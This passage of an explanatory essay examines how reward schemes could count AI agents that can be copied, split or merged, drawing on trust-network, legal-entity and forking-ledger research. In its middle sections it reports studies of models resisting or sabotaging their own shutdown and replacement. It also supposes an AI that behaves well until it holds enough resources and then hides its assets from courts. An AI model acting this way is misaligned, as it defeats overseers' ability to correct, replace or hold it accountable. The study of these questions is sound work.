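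An attacker can also act as a buyer and make false complaints that destroy trust between honest participants. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trust destroyed is at most H − 1 times what the attacker has paid honest participants, where H is the maximum number of links in a path. But the bound doesn't subtract any refunds she might get.

An organiser could in principle apply the same limit to a shared pool by paying every account at the same time. An attacker with 91 accounts and $200 of trust could then collect at most $200 of the $1,000 pool instead of $910. Honest participants whom nobody trusted yet would get nothing. Zhang and colleagues designed the system for purchases and did not test this use.

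#### The evaluation

Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. It had 1,055 owners of registered agents and 1,628 links, with a median of about $12 of trust per link. They treated parts of the network as hostile and added up to 10,000 fake accounts. The amount at risk stayed at C however many fake accounts they added. It grew to 10,000 times C under two simple rules, one that counted positive feedback and one that added up its value. They had set up those rules to make every account worth the same amount, so the contrast mostly confirms that the program matches the proof.

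The tests also produced a more informative measure, the share of honest payments that the limit would block. Only 1.8% of buyer-provider pairs in the Ethereum network had any path between them. Among 100 pairs that did, AgentValve completed only half of the payments when it allowed up to eight paths with ten links each. In 44% of cases, the network didn't contain enough trust for the payment by any route. These figures are probably optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues counted every past transfer as a satisfied purchase. On an artificial network with 8,192 participants and many more links, AgentValve completed every payment at the same settings.

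#### The cost to newcomers

A new provider has no incoming trust, so nobody can pay it. It can buy an initial amount from a *TrustRoot*, a participant the system assumes to be honest. The provider pays a nonrefundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so it pays $50 to accept up to $50 of work at a time. It can then reuse that trust after each successful job and gain more from satisfied buyers. Blockchain charges for registering and joining add between 6 and 28 cents, at the prices Zhang and colleagues use.

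An attacker who pays $50 to join can cheat buyers out of $50 before her trust runs out. If buyers always report her, she only breaks even. Splitting the fee across ten accounts gives each account $5 of trust, so the total stays the same. The fee therefore doesn't give honest participants a reason to share an account, as a flat charge per account does.

A new buyer can make a first payment through a TrustRoot without purchasing trust, provided that the TrustRoot has enough unused trust in the chosen provider. Each TrustRoot has a limited budget for new providers, and when it runs out, new providers have to wait or find another TrustRoot. Whoever chooses the TrustRoots and sets their budgets therefore decides how quickly newcomers can enter the market.

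## Whether a copyable agent can have an identity of its own

Fees, resource tests and credentials attach an identity to something other than the agent, such as a payment, a machine, a person or a company. An organiser would need none of them if it could tell one agent from another directly. For that, it needs a unit with four properties:

1. A unique claim to payment: each unit has one claim, and nobody else can collect on it.
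2. Persistence: the unit still exists when the organiser pays it, or finds a reason to penalise it.
3. Limited transferability: one controller can't buy up other participants' claims.
4. A bearer whose behaviour the reward affects: the payment reaches whatever decides how to act.

Humans meet these requirements almost automatically, because a person has one body, lives for decades, is not for sale and usually responds to money. Even so, Idena's puppeteers rented claims from people.

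### Six things an organiser could count

The table shows what happens to six candidate units when somebody copies, splits, merges or deletes an agent. Splitting here means dividing one agent's memory and tasks between successors, and merging means combining two agents' memories or weights.

| Unit | Copying | Splitting | Merging | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Still one | Still one | A new set, if somebody averages the weights | Survives while any copy of the file exists |
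| Running instance | Two | Two or more | One | Ends |
| Key or account | One, unless the copy gets a new key | One, unless a successor gets a new key | Two keys for one agent | Survives, and another agent can use it |
| Bundle of goals | One or two, depending on the goals | One if the parts still want the same thing | One if the goals agree | Survives if another agent has the same goals |
| Lineage | One | One | The agent belongs to two lineages | Survives while any descendant does |
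| Controller | One | One | Two controllers may share an agent | Unaffected |

If each set of model weights counted as one identity, everyone running the same model would share a single claim. The 35 or so members of the Fortytwo test network would have had three claims between them. An attacker could also change a few numbers in an open-weight file and present the result as a new model. Weights don't fully determine how an agent behaves, and *The Pando Problem* points out that the weights behind a helpful character could also support a sneaky one.

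*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out the options David Chalmers considers for what an AI agent is. He rejects the model, partly because a model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere. Another option is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But a service may switch from a standard model to a reasoning model mid-conversation, creating a second instance. Chalmers therefore proposes the "thread", the series of instances that carry on one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* prefers the virtual instance even when the model changes. That may be right about minds, but in a reward scheme an agent would then count as a new participant whenever it switched models. Threads avoid this problem, though an owner can still start as many as she likes.

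A key or account is much easier to handle. In the formal model that Xia and colleagues use, an agent consists of a unique account identifier, a set of keys, declared capabilities, a reference to an AI model, and a level of autonomy. Two accounts that run identical software are therefore two agents. An account gives its holder a unique claim and can last for years, but it has no behaviour of its own. Its owner can sell it, put a different agent behind it, or open another account.

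Goals are closer to what makes something an agent, but exact copies may count as one agent or two depending on what they want. Arbel and colleagues borrow the term *indexical* from philosophy for a goal that an agent wants to achieve itself. Somebody who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Two copies share a goal if they both want users to get good service, but they are rivals if each wants to provide that service itself. An organiser can't tell which kind of goal the copies have by comparing their files.

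A *lineage* is an agent and all copies descended from it. Counting lineages suits a reward scheme because copying an agent adds no claims. But the organiser has to decide where each lineage starts, since agents built on one public model share an ancestor. The first registration is an obvious starting point. The organiser also needs a record of descent, which a copy's files may not contain.

The remaining candidate, the controller, meets the requirements best. Copying software doesn't copy her, and she responds to money because she receives it. But she isn't the agent, and an organiser usually sees only her credentials.

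*This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six framings of the AI self from the literature: weights, instance, collective, lineage, character and scaffolded system (roughly, a model with its tools and surroundings). The list omits keys and controllers, presumably because nobody would consider a key to be a self. A reward scheme has to account for them, because they determine who can collect the money.

### Two equal successors

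Suppose an owner stops an agent and starts two exact copies of it on separate machines. Philosophers call the human version of this case fission. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a different body. Both patients wake up with the original person's memories and character.

The two copies, Left and Right, cannot both be the original agent. If each were the same individual as the original, they would be the same individual as each other. But deleting one leaves the other running, so they are two individuals. There is also no reason to pick one over the other as the original, since both have the same memories and the same causal connection to it.

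Parfit concluded that the original person is neither of the two resulting people, but that this matters less than it seems, because the original's memories, intentions and character continue in both. David Lewis replied that two people had existed all along, sharing a body until the operation, although for everyday purposes we would count them as one before it. On either view, if an agent is copied after dealing with an organiser on Monday, the organiser faces two agents on Tuesday that have equally good claims to be its continuation.

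A right to payment can pass from one holder to two successors, even if neither is the original. If the original was owed $100, each successor could be owed $50, or one could be owed $70 and the other $30, as long as the total is no more than $100. If each successor inherited the full claim because each was "really" the original, the organiser would owe $200 for the same work.

The organiser could instead treat whichever copy keeps the old key as the original. This choice is philosophically arbitrary, but it works for accounting purposes because the same owner usually controls both copies and can move the money between them.

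### Whether copies treat each other as themselves

If an agent decides for itself how to behave, a payment or penalty for one copy will influence another only if the second copy cares about that payment or penalty. Hao and Ho (2026) tested a related question in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They told language models about another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was them. Five open-weight models answered yes in under 1% of responses.

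Hao and Ho then trained versions of these models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" in a particular way but stated no preferences or intentions. Versions that had learned to identify with their weights described the copy as themselves in 70% of responses, compared with 80% for those that identified with their goal, 83% for those that identified with their preferences, and 0% for those that identified with the running instance.

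The training also changed which replacements the models would accept. In one scenario, a maintainer proposed shutting down the current deployment and giving its work to a replacement. The untrained models approved 47% of the time if the replacement was identical and 58% if it was unrelated. The versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time for an identical replacement and only 18% for an unrelated one.

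These were choices in written scenarios with no money at stake, so they are weak evidence about how agents would respond to pay. But they do suggest that what an agent counts as itself depends on its training. *The Artificial Self* claims more generally that such self-models cause behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite a further hint from Palisade Research, which tested whether models would sabotage their own shutdown. When researchers told the models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more.

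An organiser therefore can't assume that seizing one copy's deposit will deter the others. It is safer to rely on deterring the owner, if she is the one who loses the money.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues describe two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* ties an AI's action to a human controller. *Thick identity* distinguishes AI agents by their goals, so that a reward or penalty reaches whatever made the decision.

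They argue that thin identity is necessary but not enough. The agent's human owner may be dead, bankrupt or in another country. Even a careful owner can't monitor every decision it makes, since the point of having an agent is to avoid making those decisions herself.

Their example of thick identity concerns identical twins, Anna and Betty. If either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her own property before a court can seize it. To deter them, the law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

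Most Sybil attacks on a reward pool resemble the second case, because the attacker cares only about the combined total. If she controls both accounts, thin identity is enough for the organiser to combine them. The organiser needs thick identity when an agent multiplies on its own initiative and uses the proceeds for its own ends, so its owner neither planned the attack nor gains from it.

### The algorithmic corporation

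Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity that would supply both kinds of identity. Humans would own this *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, and AIs would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts and appear in court.

An A-corp acts through cryptographic keys. Its human owner gives a master key to an AI manager, which can issue limited permissions to other AIs. One copy might be allowed to view a home network's settings but not change them, while another can spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with a copy checks its permission against a public registry. The law treats every properly signed act as the A-corp's own, so nobody has to work out how many AIs the A-corp contains.

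This gives thin identity through the registered owner. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. Whatever its goals, an AI needs resources to pursue them, above all computing power. If it can hold resources only through an A-corp, it has a strong reason to protect that A-corp's key. If it shared full control with an AI whose goals differed, it could lose everything and have no legal remedy. It will therefore share full control only with AIs that want the same things, and give the rest narrow permissions.

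In one example, two instances of the same model have different instructions, one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it might let the Copenhagen instance look up the price of a taxi to the airport, and allow it to do more as trust grows.

Some managers will misjudge their partners, and their A-corps will waste money on internal conflict until they can no longer pay for computing and stop operating. The survivors should be those whose AIs pursue a coherent set of goals. The paper describes A-corps as "markets for personal identity".

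The argument depends on AIs being unable to get resources any other way. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't achieve this, and want the law eventually to require A-corps for AI agents that act in public. Selection may also be slow. Human companies can survive for years with managers who work against one another, particularly if a rich owner keeps paying the bills. The owner can also weaken the AIs' incentives by taking the profits as dividends and closing the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues recognise this and suggest that an owner might let successful AIs use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary.

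#### Objections and replies

Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can influence an AI that has no desires and feels no fear, as long as it behaves as if it were pursuing goals. This seems adequate for the incentive argument, though it makes the argument depend on how consistently real agents behave.

A second worry is that an AI might behave well only until it has enough resources to stop. The paper answers that an A-corp keeps those resources where courts can find and seize them, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending a legal order they profit from. But an AI that was planning to stop behaving well would presumably first move its assets out of the courts' reach.

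Some critics fear that A-corps would end up owning much of the economy. Proponents reply that the profits of automation will go to someone even without A-corps, perhaps to a few AI companies. They add that humans could tax A-corps and would keep the power to regulate them.

Arbel and colleagues also promise to discuss criminals who evade the law by switching identities. This is the most important objection for a reward scheme, but it isn't among those they answer.

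#### One owner with many A-corps

In a footnote, they argue that an owner is unlikely to create an A-corp for every instance, because each one costs money to register and needs capital. They add that separate entities would make it harder to run a business. AT&T, for example, has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

But a pool that pays per A-corp pays an owner more for having more of them, whereas AT&T's customers don't pay it more for having more subsidiaries. As with ordinary companies, forming another A-corp is worthwhile if it costs less than it adds to the owner's income. If maintenance costs $10 a month and the lost interest on $5,000 of capital is about $21, a second A-corp costs her about $31 a month. In the ten-owner pool, paid monthly, it would add $81.82 a month to her income. Duplicates that only collect payments need little coordination, so the inconvenience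 of running several entities would hardly matter.

The resource constraint thesis predicts this attack. A share of the pool is a resource, so an AI manager that needs resources has a reason to want a second A-corp, if it can find a human to own it. The pressure towards coherent goals works only within each A-corp, so it doesn't stop AIs with the same goals from running several. Those A-corps could behave like the twins who are content if either succeeds, moving assets out of one before a court acts against it.

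An organiser could respond by grouping A-corps under their owners. Arbel and colleagues want owners to disclose who they are when they form an A-corp, and want public records of any change. But they also compare an A-corp's credential to a credit card, which need not reveal its holder to the other party in an ordinary transaction. To group A-corps, the organiser would need to see who owns each one, or at least a consistent pseudonym for the owner. An owner could still name friends as owners, as people can with ordinary companies.

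### The same copy under three institutions

Copying an agent doesn't by itself determine how many participants there are. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated market for route planning. The market had 16 providers, an exact copy of each provider's planning software, and eight requesters with 64 tasks between them. The money for each task was set aside in advance, and the planners competed for four slots of computing time.

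They ran the same scenario under three sets of rules. In the first, an ordinary market, each copy entered as a new supplier with its own account. In the second, the original provider licensed the copied software, and a temporary worker without an account carried out each task and then disappeared. In the third, each copy became a legal successor of its original. It inherited the original's standing commitment to work but not its money, and all members of a lineage were jointly responsible for any task assigned to it until one of them completed the task.

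| Status of the copy | Who has to do the task | Who receives the payment | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | The supplier assigned to it | That supplier | 40 |
| Licensed software | A temporary worker | The provider that owns the software | 24, plus 64 temporary workers |
| Successor | The whole lineage | The member that does the task | 40 |

The three runs had identical work, including the routes and completion times, and differed only in the economic facts. The 40 participants are eight requesters, 16 providers and 16 copies. The licensing version leaves out the copies.

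The simulation doesn't test incentives, because nobody in it decides whether to copy. Gurney and Morstatter say it has no bearing on efficiency, equilibrium or realism. Every task succeeded, so nobody had to answer for a failed joint duty. All the providers started with empty accounts, so it made no difference that successors didn't inherit money.

Their result still shows how much depends on the rules. Suppose only one of the 16 providers makes a copy, and an organiser divides a $1,000 bonus equally among the providers it recognises. Under the licensing rules, each provider gets $62.50 and copying earns nothing extra. Under the market rules, there are 17 providers, and the original and its copy together collect $117.65. They would collect the same under the successor rules, which count them as two providers even though they share a duty.

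The successor rules resemble some company law, such as a Kansas statute for dividing a limited liability company, but Gurney and Morstatter found no existing institution that combined all of the rules' features. They also cite research on software permissions that covers the missing part, how to divide what the parent already had.

### Dividing the parent's claim

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to spend 100 units. The agent produces two modified versions of itself, and each passes a safety check. If each version inherits the original's permission, the two can spend 200 units between them, although nobody approved the increase. Zhu and Wang propose the rule "Forking creates principals, not authority" to prevent this.

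An external ledger, which the agents cannot alter, enforces this. When an agent forks, the ledger permanently deactivates the parent and activates its children in a single step, so that parent and children can never spend at the same time. If the parent had a limit of *c* and has spent *s*, the children's limits must satisfy

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ ≤ c − s

Suppose the parent has spent 30 of its 100 units. It can pass on the remaining 70, perhaps 40 to one child and 30 to the other. If the second child spends 10 and then forks, it can give its own children 12 and 8. The 40 units spent so far and the remaining limits of 40, 12 and 8 still add up to 100. Zhu and Wang prove that the bound holds however often the agents fork.

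In effect, the ledger's treatment of copies matches Parfit's answer that neither child is the parent. Each child gets a new identifier, and together they receive what the parent had left.

The ledger registers an agent restored from a backup as a new descendant, so the agent doesn't regain old permissions or anything its predecessors spent. A reward scheme needs the same protection. Otherwise, an owner could collect a payment, restore the previous day's agent, and claim the payment again, because that agent's records would still show it as due.

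Zhu and Wang built a prototype that made the intended decision in all 64 replays of 32 test cases. This shows that the program follows its rules, but not how the system would fare against real attackers.

Their rule concerns permission to act, but an organiser can apply it to claims on a reward pool. Each participant starts with one claim, and a copy receives part of its parent's. In the ten-agent pool, an owner who declares one copy has two half-claims worth $50 each. If she declares 90 copies and divides her claim equally, each of her 91 agents gets about $1.10. Her total is $100 in both cases, so the split gain is zero. She can make copies whenever they are useful without worrying that the organiser will mistake them for an attack.

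This works only if payments are proportional to claims. If the organiser paid according to the square root of each claim, her two half-claims would earn $136 instead of $100. A minimum payment per account, or a free allowance like Exa's, would also let her gain by splitting her claim, unless the organiser divided that as well.

The rule is also wrong for work that the organiser can price directly. If a second copy finds another software bug, its owner should get another payment. Conservation is meant for what a participant receives just for taking part, such as an equal share, a free quota or a vote.

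#### Merging, deletion and reputation

Zhu and Wang exclude merging. If one agent is allowed to read confidential data and another is allowed to send messages outside the company, a merged agent with both permissions could leak the data, which neither could do alone. Merging is simpler when the agents only hold claims to money, because the merged agent can hold both claims and its owners gain nothing, since the total is unchanged.

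Deleting a copy is harmless too if its claim lapses or returns to its siblings. But an owner could avoid a penalty by deleting the copy that cheated and keeping the rest. In Zhu and Wang's ledger, revoking an ancestor's permission disables every descendant that depends on it. An organiser could similarly withhold payment from a whole lineage.

Reputation is harder to divide. Suppose an agent with 500 good reviews makes a copy of itself. Giving each of them 250 would mislead customers, because the copy is just as good at the job. But if both keep all 500, the owner can use one to cheat customers and still attract business with the other. Reputation would work better if an agent and all its copies shared a single record, so that a bad review of one counted against them all. Gurney and Morstatter leave open when a copy should inherit reputation or liabilities, and what rules would make joint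 obligations change behaviour.

### Copies that nobody declares

An owner who doesn't declare a copy can register it as a newcomer with its own full claim. The table compares her options in the $1,000 pool, which she shares with nine other owners.

| What she does | Total claims in the pool | Her payment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one agent | 10 | $100 |
| Declares 1 copy | 10 | $100 |
| Declares 90 copies | 10 | $100 |
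| Hides 1 copy | 11 | $182 |
| Hides 9 copies | 19 | $526 |
| Hides 90 copies | 100 | $910 |

The conservation rule therefore removes the gain only from declared copying and gives owners no reason to declare their copies. An owner can even comply with the rule for declared forks by copying her agent before she registers it, so that the organiser sees two newcomers and no fork.

Zhu and Wang's proof assumes that every descendant has a registered parent before it becomes active. This is reasonable in their setting, because permissions come only from the ledger. Somebody can secretly copy an agent's files, but they gain nothing by hiding the copy, because the system will refuse its requests until the ledger gives it a share of its parent's permissions. When an open reward scheme gives every newcomer a full claim just for registering, a hidden copy can gain a full claim of its own.

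An organiser could close this gap by giving newcomers nothing until someone independent of them grants them a claim. Zhu and Wang similarly require a fresh grant from outside the old lineage to start a new line of authority. The organiser would no longer have to count agents, but it would have to decide who deserves a new grant. That decision would depend on a fee, proof of personhood or a company credential, and would inherit their weaknesses. In the ten-agent pool, a second grant is worth $81.82 to an owner, regardless of how many copies she runs or which of them counts as the original.
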